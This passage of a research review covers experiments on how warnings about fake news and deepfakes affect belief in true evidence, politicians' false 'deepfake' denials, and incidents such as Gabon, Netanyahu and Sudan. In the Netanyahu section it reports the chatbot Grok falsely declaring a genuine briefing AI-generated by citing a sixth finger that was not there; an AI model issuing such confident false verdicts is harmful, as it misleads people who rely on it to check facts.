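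Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News*, did measure belief in other, true items. On 8 and 9 May 2017 they recruited 2,994 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A control group went straight to the final questions. Everyone else saw nine political headlines formatted as Facebook posts, six false and three true. For some participants, four of the false headlines were tagged as disputed by the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact. For others, the same four were tagged as rated false by the fact-checkers.

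The tags reduced belief in the headlines they were attached to. Without a tag or a warning, 29% of responses rated a false headline as somewhat or very accurate. This fell to 19% with the "Disputed" tag and 16% with the "Rated false" tag. Belief in the three true headlines did not fall. On a four-point scale, it was 0.06 points higher in the "Disputed" group and 0.03 points higher in the "Rated false" group, and neither difference was statistically significant.

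Debunking four false headlines had no measurable effect on belief in true ones. Clayton and colleagues' participants saw each tag together with its headline, so they had no time to believe the story first, whereas Weikmann and colleagues revealed the truth afterwards. The tags also told participants exactly which headlines were false. A reader in 1925 learned only that one famous story was false, and had no similar guide to the claims in the Bryce Report.

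### General warnings

A general warning gives no such guide. In *Priming and Fake News* (2019), Van Duyn and Collier had some participants read tweets in which prominent people discussed fake news. These participants then identified real news less accurately and reported lower trust in the media. The trust result is fragile because it was only borderline (p = 0.06) when the researchers used a statistical model better suited to their trust scale. The participants were again Mechanical Turk workers, according to a research review by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Don't mention the fake news* (2020).

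By the time of this experiment, American politicians were dismissing reporting they disliked as "fake news". Some participants may therefore have taken the tweets as a warning about fabricated stories, and others as an attack on real newspapers. That makes it hard to separate the effect of a warning from that of a denial.

Clayton and colleagues tested a clearer warning in the same experiment as their tags. Before seeing any headlines, half of the participants read advice on spotting false news, modelled on a message Facebook had shown its users. This lowered the rated accuracy of false headlines by 0.08 of a point and of true headlines by 0.12. The drops are the same in standard deviations, a common unit for comparing effects across studies, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small.

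Like Warning A earlier, the warning made people slightly more suspicious of everything. The gap between true and false headlines narrowed by 0.04 points, which is within the margin of error, so there is no good evidence that discernment got worse. There is also no sign that it improved, which was Facebook's aim.

The warning lowered belief in true headlines among participants who then saw nine headlines without tags. When some of the false headlines were tagged "Rated false", the warning no longer had this effect (the estimated change was a rise of 0.02). The probability model predicts a similar recovery when people think someone is catching the fakes. But the experiment used only three true headlines, and the researchers had not predicted this result, so it needs to be replicated.

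In an experiment with 1,305 people, van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) similarly found that warnings about the threat of misinformation made accurate news seem less credible (*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*). Adding media-literacy messages that put the threat into proportion did not reliably prevent this.

### Warnings about deepfakes

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on video. It reports two online experiments with American adults, run in the spring and autumn of 2020. In both, some participants saw a political video under a message that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was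 a deepfake, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake version with a computer-generated face. Without the warning, people could not tell the two apart. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the genuine video by 0.73. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, and the warning did not help people identify the fake.

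The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promises to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants in the analysis all knew that Romney was a Republican, so the promise should have surprised them. The warning increased the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also reduced the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

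That last result shows that the warning changed what people believed about the politician, as well as how they labeled the clip. They had just watched genuine evidence of the politician's past position, and the warning made them less likely to accept that the politician had held it. In the earlier example, this would be like a resident watching the mayor take the bribe and then saying that the mayor never took one.

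The warning's position directly above one particular clip may partly explain the size of the effect. Ternovski and colleagues describe the warning as general information because it did not state that the video below was fake, but viewers could reasonably wonder why it was there. A television report about deepfakes gives people less reason to suspect a clip they see days later. Both clips also showed politicians saying unexpected things, which are easier to doubt than an ordinary speech.

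The researchers acknowledge some of these limits. They used a convenience sample, left out the news source that would normally carry such a warning, and tested only alarming language. In the first experiment, slightly more people dropped out of one group than out of the others. The effects remained when the researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers.

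### Experiments that found no extra doubt

Mentioning misinformation does not always make people doubt the news. *Does media coverage of fake news affect citizens' reactions to misinformation* describes an experiment that researchers ran with a national news magazine in Denmark. People who had been thinking about fake news reacted to a news report much like everyone else. The researchers had registered in advance a prediction that these people would be less willing to change their minds in response to the report.

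*How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, a short book from 2024, reports that news coverage of misinformation can increase trust in the media. One explanation is that many Americans see established news organisations as a defence against false information, so these organisations seem more useful when people are reminded of the threat. This fits the economic model of Campante and colleagues, in which careful outlets become more valuable as misinformation spreads.

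These results don't necessarily contradict those of Ternovski and colleagues. A person may trust a newspaper more because it warns about deepfakes, and still doubt an unfamiliar video of a politician. The effect of a warning on people probably also depends on whether it points them to a reliable source. The message above the Romney clip contained only a warning that video could be fake.

### Warnings about the wrong item

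Fact-checkers and detection software sometimes label true items as false. In *Fake Claims of Fake News*, Freeze, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) studied valid and mistaken warnings given after people had seen the news. Valid warnings helped people discard false information, but only slightly. Mistaken warnings made authentic news less credible and led people to reject true information, which the researchers call the "tainted truth" effect. Mistaken warnings also made it harder for people to form and keep accurate political knowledge.

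A mistaken warning causes doubt in a different way from the spillover that Clayton and colleagues looked for, because it names the item people go on to doubt. People who believe the warning are being reasonable, since readers should lower their belief in anything rejected by a fact-checker who is usually right. The fact-checker made the error, and better reasoning by readers would not prevent it.

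This kind of error could become more common as people rely on automated detectors. If a platform based public warnings on detectors as unreliable as those Shykula and colleagues tested, it would label many genuine recordings as fake. *Fake Claims of Fake News* found that valid warnings helped only weakly, so the wrong labels might harm viewers more than the right ones helped them.

### Fact-checks, literacy tips and news reports

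The broadest comparison is by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. Between 30 August and 27 October 2022 they tested six kinds of message on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant outside the control group saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. There were two versions of each type of message:

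- One fact-check concentrated on the person or outlet that had made a false claim, and the other on the claim itself.
- One set of media-literacy tips explained how to spot fake news, and the other how to spot political bias in the news.
- One news report described the problem of misinformation without any context, and the other added that misinformation is less widespread than people often think.

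Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false political claims. Hoes and colleagues use "scepticism" to mean lower ratings of true claims, which is closer to doubt than to scepticism as defined earlier.

In the United States, five of the six messages lowered belief in false claims, and four lowered belief in true ones. The fact-checks reduced the rated accuracy of false claims the most, by 0.35 to 0.37 points. The fact-check that focused on the speaker also lowered belief in true claims by 0.11 points, while the one about the claim itself did not lower it significantly. Both fact-checks improved discernment between true and false claims, but the literacy tips and news reports did not.

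The results were less encouraging in Poland, where only the fact-checks significantly reduced belief in false claims, while four of the six messages reduced belief in true ones. No message improved discernment, and the news report without context made it worse. The fact-check about the claim itself caused doubt about true claims and the one about the speaker caused no significant doubt, the reverse of the earlier result. The researchers found almost no significant differences between the two versions of any message, so fact-checkers should not choose between versions on this evidence.

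In Hong Kong no message had a significant effect, although the estimates were mostly in the same direction. Only 9% of that sample was 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two countries, and the researchers suggest that younger people may already have known more about misinformation. In all three countries, the messages mostly did not change trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions. People could therefore doubt particular true claims without losing trust in the institutions, and a survey about trust would not have detected that doubt.

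The effect of the news report with added context is hard to reconcile with the probability model. Telling people that misinformation is rare should make them more willing to believe true claims, but in both the United States and Poland it made them less willing. Participants may have noticed only that the subject was misinformation and become wary. More than a third failed a question checking whether they had understood what their message was about. The report also gave no figure for how rare misinformation is, and including one might have made the point clearer.

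### The dispute over inoculation games

Inoculation here means exposing people to a weak dose of a manipulative technique so that they can resist it later. In the best-known example, the online game *Bad News*, players pretend to run a fake news operation and learn methods such as impersonating experts and stirring up anger. In early studies, players rated misleading posts as less reliable after the game, which seemed to show that it worked.

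Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalysed data from five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, a method from signal detection theory. Suppose a player rates every post from 1 to 7 for reliability. The analyst first counts only posts rated 7 as accepted, then those rated 6 or 7, and so on, and plots the share of true posts accepted against the share of false posts accepted at each step. A player who becomes more suspicious of everything moves along the same curve, while one who gets better at telling true from false has a higher curve.

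When the true and false posts were comparable, people were no better at telling them apart after playing the games. Players had become more likely to call any post false, including true ones. On this reading, part of the games' apparent success was this response bias, which the original analyses had not separated from discernment.

Researchers who develop such games replied with new data. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder and colleagues, 2024) reported five trials with 2,283 participants. Players who also practised on example posts and were told which of their answers were right became better at telling manipulative posts from others. Simchon and colleagues (2025) then pooled 33 inoculation experiments in a signal detection analysis and concluded that inoculation improved discernment without making people generally more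 suspicious.

The two sides now agree that studies must measure discernment and response bias separately. They still disagree about how well the original games work, and the results depend partly on the choice of test posts. If every false post uses angry language and every true post is calm, players can score well by rejecting angry posts. That strategy would fail on an accurate but angry report of a massacre. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis's list of devices had the same weakness.

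In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. How well people judge genuine clips matters just as much. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) cites earlier work in which tips about AI-generated images helped people recognise fakes but made them worse at recognising real images. The training tested in the paper avoided this problem.

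### Whether people start out too trusting or too doubtful

People usually err towards doubt when they judge news, according to Pfänder and Altay (2025). *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined results from 67 articles, with about 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. They therefore had more to gain from accepting more true news than from rejecting more false news, which weakens the case for messages that make people more suspicious.

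The caution about the clip-sorting tests described earlier also applies to Pfänder and Altay's result, and the result may not apply to synthetic video. Ternovski and colleagues' unwarned participants tended to think the deepfake was genuine, and Xue and colleagues' participants did not lean either way on average.

How much a warning helps also depends on how common false items are. If a share s of items is false, a message improves accuracy overall when

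s × (drop in belief in false items) > (1 − s) × (drop in belief in true items)

The table shows the share at which the two sides are equal. The studies use different scales, but each row uses the same scale for true and false items, so you can compare the last column across rows.

| Message | Drop for false items | Drop for true items | Share of false items needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
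| General warning about false news (Clayton and colleagues, 2017 data) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Deepfake warning above a clip (Ternovski and colleagues, first experiment, 2020 data) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 59% |
| News report on misinformation, no context (Hoes and colleagues, US, 2022 data) | 0.142 | 0.125 | 47% |
| News report on misinformation, with context (Hoes and colleagues, US, 2022 data) | 0.271 | 0.132 | 33% |
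| Fact-check concentrating on the speaker (Hoes and colleagues, US, 2022 data) | 0.352 | 0.106 | 23% |

If 5% of what people see is false, as in the earlier example of 1,000 clips, every message in the table does more harm than good. Hoes and colleagues make the same argument, citing evidence that most people rarely encounter misinformation. The balance could be very different for the anonymous clips that circulate in the hours after a disaster, if most of them are fake.

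These break-even points are rough. The margin of error on true claims alone would put the fact-check's figure anywhere from 3 to 36%. The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful, though believing a fake video that starts a riot is much worse than doubting a true report about a budget. And it leaves out other effects of fact-checks, such as making politicians more careful about what they claim.

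### How long the doubt lasts

Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again a week later and found that all the effects had disappeared. The participants no longer doubted either the true or the false claims more than the control group did. If this is typical, a single correction or warning has little lasting effect, whether harmful or helpful.

Few other researchers have checked whether the doubt lasts. Clayton and colleagues and Ternovski and colleagues both measured belief in the same survey as the warning. Geissler and colleagues note that research on such interventions has mostly measured immediate effects, and they retested their own participants after two weeks. Another experiment followed American and Dutch participants after they saw a deepfake of a politician. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that the damage to the politician's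 reputation had largely faded by the end of the week. Doubt about video may fade at a different rate.

Outside the laboratory, people hear warnings repeatedly. Ternovski and colleagues suggest that more exposure to news about deepfakes could increase doubt, although seeing deepfakes repeatedly might weaken people's reaction to a warning. An experiment with one warning can't show the effect of repetition. Cavendish-Bentinck still remembered the corpse factory story in 1943, eighteen years after Chamberlain disowned it, but books and school lessons had kept it in circulation.

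## Experiments on calling true evidence fake

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022 to test whether people dismiss a denial because the accused person has an obvious reason to lie. These experiments are the largest body of evidence on the liar's dividend.

### Real scandals and invented denials

The scandals were offensive remarks that four politicians had really made. According to the supplement to Schiff and colleagues' paper, the politicians were the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. People in a pilot study had found the remarks similarly embarrassing and thought that someone could plausibly have faked them. None of the four held or was seeking office, so the experiments could not affect an election.

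Each participant either watched a politician make one remark in a video clip of about ten seconds or read a transcript of it. Some then saw a denial that the researchers had written in the politician's name. In one version, the politician created uncertainty by objecting that misinformation is now so common that "you can't know what's true". In the other, the politician rallied supporters by saying that opponents would say anything to hurt the politician but "my supporters know who's really on their side", as quoted in Williamson's summary of the research for policymakers, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. The politician called the story false and misleading if participants had read the transcript, and called the video a deepfake if they had watched it.

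In four of the experiments, a control group saw no reply, as if the politician had kept quiet. Participants then rated on five-point scales whether they would support the politician, defend him, vote for him and donate to him. The researchers combined these answers into a support score. They also asked whether participants believed the story and trusted the media.

| Fieldwork | Participants | Form of the scandal | Replies compared |
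|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty denial, rallying denial |
| Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty denial with and without a fact-check, rallying denial |
| October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology, plain denial, uncertainty denial |
| November 2022 (repeat of February 2021) | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty denial, rallying denial |
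| November 2022 (new question about belief) | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty denial, rallying denial |

### Denials of written reports

Both denials raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal. Across the four experiments with a control group that read no reply from the politician, the uncertainty denial raised the support score by 0.17 standard deviations and the rallying denial by 0.21. In February 2021, about 44% of those who read about the scandal without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who also read a denial.

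Both denials worked fairly broadly, although Schiff and colleagues had expected the rallying denial to work mainly on the politician's own party and the uncertainty denial mainly on independents. The rallying denial raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. The uncertainty denial seemed weaker among opponents, but that difference was not significant among participants who passed the attention checks.

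The table below illustrates these shifts with data from the supplement. It shows how people who read a transcript in the November 2022 repeat experiment responded to the statement "I would support the politician." Each percentage is based on roughly 200 to 350 people.

| Participant's party | Reply | Strongly disagreed | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the politician's | Silence | 12% | 23% |
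| | Uncertainty denial | 4% | 40% |
| | Rallying denial | 4% | 36% |
| Independent | Silence | 31% | 11% |
| | Uncertainty denial | 17% | 13% |
| | Rallying denial | 17% | 14% |
| Opposing party | Silence | 72% | 3% |
| | Uncertainty denial | 55% | 6% |
| | Rallying denial | 59% | 4% |

The denials made opponents less hostile but won over very few of them. Most of the new supporters came from the politician's own party, and their votes could decide whether a damaged candidate survives a primary election.

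This is compatible with WashU's report that people are more likely to doubt a scandal that makes their own party look bad, whatever the evidence. Partisans on each side start with very different levels of support and belief, but a denial can still move both sides in the same direction.

### Denials of video

Calling a video a deepfake mostly failed to raise support. In February 2021, neither the uncertainty denial nor the rallying denial raised support among people who had watched the clip, and the difference in effect between text and video was narrowly statistically significant for both (p = 0.048 and p = 0.041). In the November 2022 repeat, the uncertainty denial failed again, but the rallying denial raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

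Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for the change. By the time of the repeat, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The repeat also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties were stronger, and its participants came from a different survey company. Two experiments are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

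The comparison between text and video is also slightly uneven. A politician can dispute a written story just by saying it is wrong, but calling a video a deepfake means claiming that someone went to the effort of faking it. Some of the difference may therefore arise because the deepfake claim is harder to believe, rather than because video is more convincing.

### Belief in the scandal and trust in the media

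The first experiments did not show that denials made people doubt the scandal. Support for the politician rose in February 2021 and in the November 2022 repeat, but belief in "the story about the politician" did not fall significantly. That wording was ambiguous, because participants might have taken "the story" to include the politician's claim that the scandal was false.

In the other November 2022 experiment, the researchers instead quoted the remark and asked whether the politician "really said" it. Among people who saw no reply, 44% believed he had. This fell to 36% after the uncertainty denial and 35% after the rallying denial, and more people said they were unsure. A short statement from the accused thus lowered belief in an accurate report. These results bear most directly on whether denials make people reject true evidence, but everyone in this experiment read a transcript, so it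 can't show whether a denial would have the same effect on belief in a video.

Denials did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence, for either text or video. Trust was already low, with 23 to 33% of people in the control groups saying they trusted the media. In October 2021, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after an uncertainty denial than after an apology. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporting was right.

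People may have come to doubt particular true items without trusting the media less, as in the experiment by Hoes and colleagues. Schiff and colleagues did not ask participants about an unrelated true story after the denial, so they did not test whether doubt spread to other true stories.

### Apologies and plain denials

In October 2021 the uncertainty denial produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology based on the one Murtha had made for his remark. A plain denial, which did not mention misinformation, did not do significantly better than the apology or significantly worse than the uncertainty denial. The estimated difference between the two denials was 0.06 standard deviations.

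This leaves a gap in the evidence for a liar's dividend in Chesney and Citron's sense, which depends on calling true evidence fake becoming more persuasive as people learn about fakes. If saying "I never said that" works about as well, politicians may be gaining no more than liars always have. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that plain denials may also have become more effective, since listeners who know about fakes can suspect one without being told. An experiment run entirely in 2021 can't distinguish these possibilities.

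### Fact-checking the denial

The spring 2021 experiment also tested whether a fact-check could counter the uncertainty denial. After reading the denial, some participants read a statement attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation. The statement acknowledged that the politician disputed the story but said there was evidence that he had made the comments as originally reported. The denial alone raised support for the politician by 0.08 standard deviations compared with silence. When the fact-check followed the denial, support was 0.01 standard deviations lower than with silence.

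Schiff and colleagues conclude that fact-checking can eliminate the dividend. The result is encouraging but weak, because the denial's effect in this experiment was small and only borderline significant, so there was little for the fact-check to remove. The margin of error for the group that saw the fact-check runs from about −0.10 to +0.08, so the whole gain could have survived. The researchers also tested the fact-check only on text and only against the uncertainty denial.

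The experiment also tested the fact-check under unusually favourable conditions. Everyone in the fact-check group saw the correction immediately, and the politician could not respond. In a real campaign, the politician could repeat the denial, attack the fact-checkers or reach more people than the correction does. At the end of the experiment, fewer than 2% of participants clicked on further resources for spotting fakes.

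In their Brookings article, the researchers recommend that fact-checkers examine politicians' denials as well as the original stories. The experiment was weak, but the recommendation makes sense because the fact-checks that Hoes and colleagues tested improved discernment more reliably than general messages about misinformation.

### Does video still withstand denials?

Williamson notes that Schiff and colleagues finished their fieldwork before convincing deepfake tools were widely available. In the model of the mayor's clip, a denial should be more convincing when people know that fakes are common. A result from 2021 could therefore be out of date even if it was correct at the time.

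A German experiment from early 2024 suggests that people have become more receptive to denials of video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people a genuine clip of a serving American politician slurring their words in a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a denial that called the clip a deepfake and stressed how uncertain information had become.

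People who read the denial rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.39 out of 7, while those who read the apology rated it at 2.97. For Comey the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01. The denial also made people more likely to think the genuine clip was manipulated. On a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, the average rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey. Trust in the media did not differ significantly between the two groups, but in the American comparison of a denial with an apology, trust was lower after the denial.

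Grohmann and colleagues also suggest why the earlier denials of video failed. Half of the clips Schiff and colleagues used were somewhat familiar to their participants, and people tend to find familiar information more credible. The German participants had little familiarity with either politician, so their situation was closer to that of voters when a scandal first breaks, which is also when politicians are most likely to deny it.

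However, the German experiment had no control group in which the politician said nothing, so it shows that lying can work better than confessing even when there is a video, but not that it works better than silence. Apologising for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so the ratings may have differed partly because the apology hurt the politician. The question about manipulation has the same problem, because an admission gives viewers a reason to accept the clip. The sample was also small and consisted mostly of students, who could not vote for either politician.

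Other evidence suggests that people still tend to trust video. Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026) reports that 58.7% of participants were convinced that synthetic videos were real, and that people who considered themselves familiar with deepfakes were no better at recognising them. People this ready to accept fakes might also be hard to talk out of believing a genuine clip. But the figure measures what participants believed after watching a video, not after its subject had called it fake.

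The claim that video withstands false denials is therefore much less secure than it was in 2021. It was based mainly on one experiment, the 2022 repeat supported it for only one of the two denials, and the German result suggests the opposite. Repeating the American experiment now, with a silent control group and unfamiliar clips, would show how much has changed.

Audio may be more vulnerable than video to false claims of fakery, because listeners have no face or setting to check. Schiff and colleagues left audio for future research. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, offers limited evidence. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared a recording in which General al-Burhan, Sudan's military leader, supposedly discussed an attack on civilians. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. The researchers analysed 106 of the most-liked comments and found that commenters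 generally distrusted the post, but mostly because it conflicted with their political views. The same reasoning would lead them to reject a genuine recording that conflicted with those views.

### A genuine speech labelled a deepfake

Sometimes the person calling a recording fake is an opponent of the speaker. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch participants a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans of the European Commission called for joint action on climate change. Some then saw a fabricated fact-check saying that the video contained inaccurate claims. Others saw one saying that the climate lobby had used AI to fake Timmermans's words. A third group saw no fact-check at first, though some of them saw one three days later.

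Both accusations made the video less credible. People found the deepfake accusation harder to believe than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it lowered the video's credibility about as much. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's average credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without an accusation, 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. People evidently did not have to fully believe the accusation to find the video less credible.

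The main experiment's results were somewhat noisy. Three groups had seen no accusation by the end of the first session, and the group shown the deepfake accusation differed significantly from only two of them. Two of these three groups also differed from each other, although the researchers had treated them identically up to that point. The loss of credibility lasted at least three days.

The accusations lowered trust in the speech most among people who considered climate change urgent, at least in the first session. Hameleers and Marquart had predicted the opposite, because these people had the most reason to defend the speech. They suggest that people who care about a subject pay more attention to apparent errors, while those who already distrusted the message had less trust to lose.

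Support for the European climate policies in the speech did not change. Most participants probably already had an opinion about climate policy, and a short video is a small part of the case for it. The result might be different when the recording is the main evidence, as with the mayor accused of taking a bribe.

A false fact-check also differs from a politician's denial because it seems to carry the authority of a supposedly independent checker. The Dutch result is therefore closer to the effect of mistaken warnings, which Freeze and colleagues studied, than to the liar's dividend. It also shows a weakness in fact-checking as a remedy, since a dishonest campaign can imitate the format.

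### Support is not the same as belief

Support for a politician is a natural measure of the liar's dividend, but it doesn't reliably show whether voters doubt the evidence, because a voter may think the politician made the remark and still admire the refusal to apologise. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a denial may also signal strength, or show that the politician shares the voter's distrust of mainstream media. In spring 2021, participants who believed the uncertainty denial were no less likely than others to believe the scandal, which is hard to explain if the denial worked only by changing what they believed had happened.

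Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings, about a sixth, came from the belief that the clip was manipulated. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not assign that belief at random, but it suggests that the denial helped mostly in other ways, or that the apology hurt.

People can also stop believing a video but still be influenced by it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), most participants relied on a deepfake when judging a person's guilt, even though they had been warned beforehand that it was fake. This included people who said they believed the warning, although the way the researchers framed the task may partly explain the result. Similarly, in the deepfake experiment described by PsyPost, seeing the fake twice did more damage to the politician's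 reputation among Americans but did not make its claims more believable. A mayor who convinces residents that a genuine video is fake might therefore still lose their votes.

Each denial in these experiments appeared only once, and in the American and German ones it followed the evidence almost immediately. Schiff and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate the effect, since a real denial often arrives after people have formed an opinion. But a serving politician with a loyal following and friendly news outlets might gain more than a retired one. Repetition might strengthen the excuse by making it familiar, or weaken it if people tire of a politician who calls every damaging story fake.

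The denials were also all false. None of these experiments compared them with honest denials of deepfakes, so the results can't show whether people tell false denials from honest ones.

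## Documented incidents: real recordings dismissed as AI

In the experiments, researchers wrote the denials and participants had little at stake. Outside the experiments, people have called genuine recordings fake during wars, political crises and a lawsuit over a death. These incidents show how such disputes begin and what settles them. In several of them, someone other than the person recorded cast doubt on the recording.

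### Leaders rumoured to be ill or dead

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, went abroad for medical treatment in October 2018 and stayed out of public view for months. The government released only a few pictures and a silent video, and in December the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke. Bongo then gave a televised New Year address, which the opposition politician Bruno Ben Moubamba argued was a deepfake, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the "Deepfake" Video* (2019). Critics noted that Bongo sounded different from his earlier speeches and blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate.

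Hany Farid thought something looked wrong with the video, while the detection company Deeptrace Labs thought it was not a deepfake, but neither was certain. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who believed the government was hiding President Bongo's condition, still thought the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the differences. A stroke can stiffen the face and alter speech, so the oddities fitted a genuine video of a sick man at least as well as a fake. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* notes that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be a deepfake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

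A week after the address, soldiers announced on state radio that they had formed a "national restoration council", but their coup failed within hours. According to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019), the soldiers said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to carry out his duties. They could have drawn that conclusion even if they believed the video was genuine. Gabon has nonetheless become a standard example of the harm that suspicion of deepfakes can do, and Mother Jones wrote in a headline that the video helped bring the country "to the brink".

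Gabon's government had also given people good reason to be suspicious. *Gabon*, by the digital rights group Internet Without Borders, describes how the authorities censored news sites that questioned the president's health, including one that had asked whether the address was a deepfake. People who can't get reliable news about a president's health will look for clues in his face, whether or not they have heard of AI.

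A similar rumour about Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spread in March 2026, in the second week of the Iran war. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumour from a cancelled visit by American envoys to his absence from a military cabinet meeting on 11 March. The same day, someone posted a video, apparently AI-generated, of a man resembling Netanyahu lying on a heap of rubble. Netanyahu gave a press briefing on 12 March. Social media users then shared a screenshot of it in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers, and said the briefing was AI-generated and Netanyahu was dead.

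He had five fingers on each hand throughout the footage. Sources listed in an earlier fact-check by Tuquero show that the briefing also went out live and that Reuters and Bloomberg reported on it. But when users asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, it answered that the footage was AI-generated and cited the supposed six fingers, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. This was a mistaken warning like those that Freeze and colleagues tested, except that it came from a chatbot that people were using as a fact-checker.

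Netanyahu posted a video from a coffee shop on 15 March, holding up both hands to show his fingers, and another from outdoors the next day. Some people doubted these too, saying that his coffee should have spilled, that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, and that a ring vanished from his finger. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in the coffee shop video to footage of the same shop from September 2025, and the shop posted its own pictures of the visit. Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of AI in the coffee shop video. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analyzed the videos, but they established that the screen showed a date in 2026.

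Under the probability model, some initial doubt was reasonable. A government at war might well conceal its leader's death, so an official fake was more likely than it would be for an ordinary press briefing. By 16 March, however, there were several videos from different places and pictures from the coffee shop. Anyone who answered each new piece of evidence with a new objection was behaving like a cynic, although the objections may have come from different people.

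On 17 March Netanyahu appeared in another video, this time with the American ambassador, who said the president had sent him to make sure Netanyahu was all right. As an allied government's representative, the ambassador was a much less impartial witness than the rival editors Eisenhower brought to the camps in 1945, and people who suspected both governments had little reason to trust him.

Nobody knows how many people believed the rumour. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but posts that mocked or denied the rumour could contain the same words.

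### Actual and perceived deepfakes in Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, by Eilaf Mohamed, distinguishes actual deepfakes from "perceived" ones, which are genuine recordings that people dismiss as AI. Mohamed found that AI-generated disinformation was still rare in Sudanese social media feeds, but accusations of AI use were a prominent problem. Some accusations came from politicians protecting themselves, which is known as the liar's dividend, and others came from members of the public rejecting what they did not want to believe.

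The politician Mubarak Ardol provides the clearest example of a self-interested denial. In 2023 someone leaked a recording in which Ardol and two other men discussed the 2018 revolution and leading political figures in embarrassing terms. That July, Ardol posted a "joint public statement" on X claiming that opponents had made the recording with AI. He argued that samples of the men's voices were publicly available and that anyone could now imitate a voice, even a dead person's. Later investigations found the recording was authentic.

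Mohamed analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement and compared them with the replies to the fake recording of al-Burhan described earlier. Mohamed labels most replies to both posts "distrusting", but the word means nearly opposite things in the two cases.

| Post | The recording | What a "distrusting" reply rejected | Distrusting | Trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli presenter shares a recording of al-Burhan | AI-generated | The recording, or the presenter's account of it | 82.1% | 9.4% |
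| Ardol calls a leaked recording AI-generated | Genuine | Ardol's claim that it was AI-generated | 91.4% | 1.9% |

Most of Ardol's commenters therefore accepted true evidence and rejected a false denial, so if this was a test of the liar's dividend, the denial did not work.

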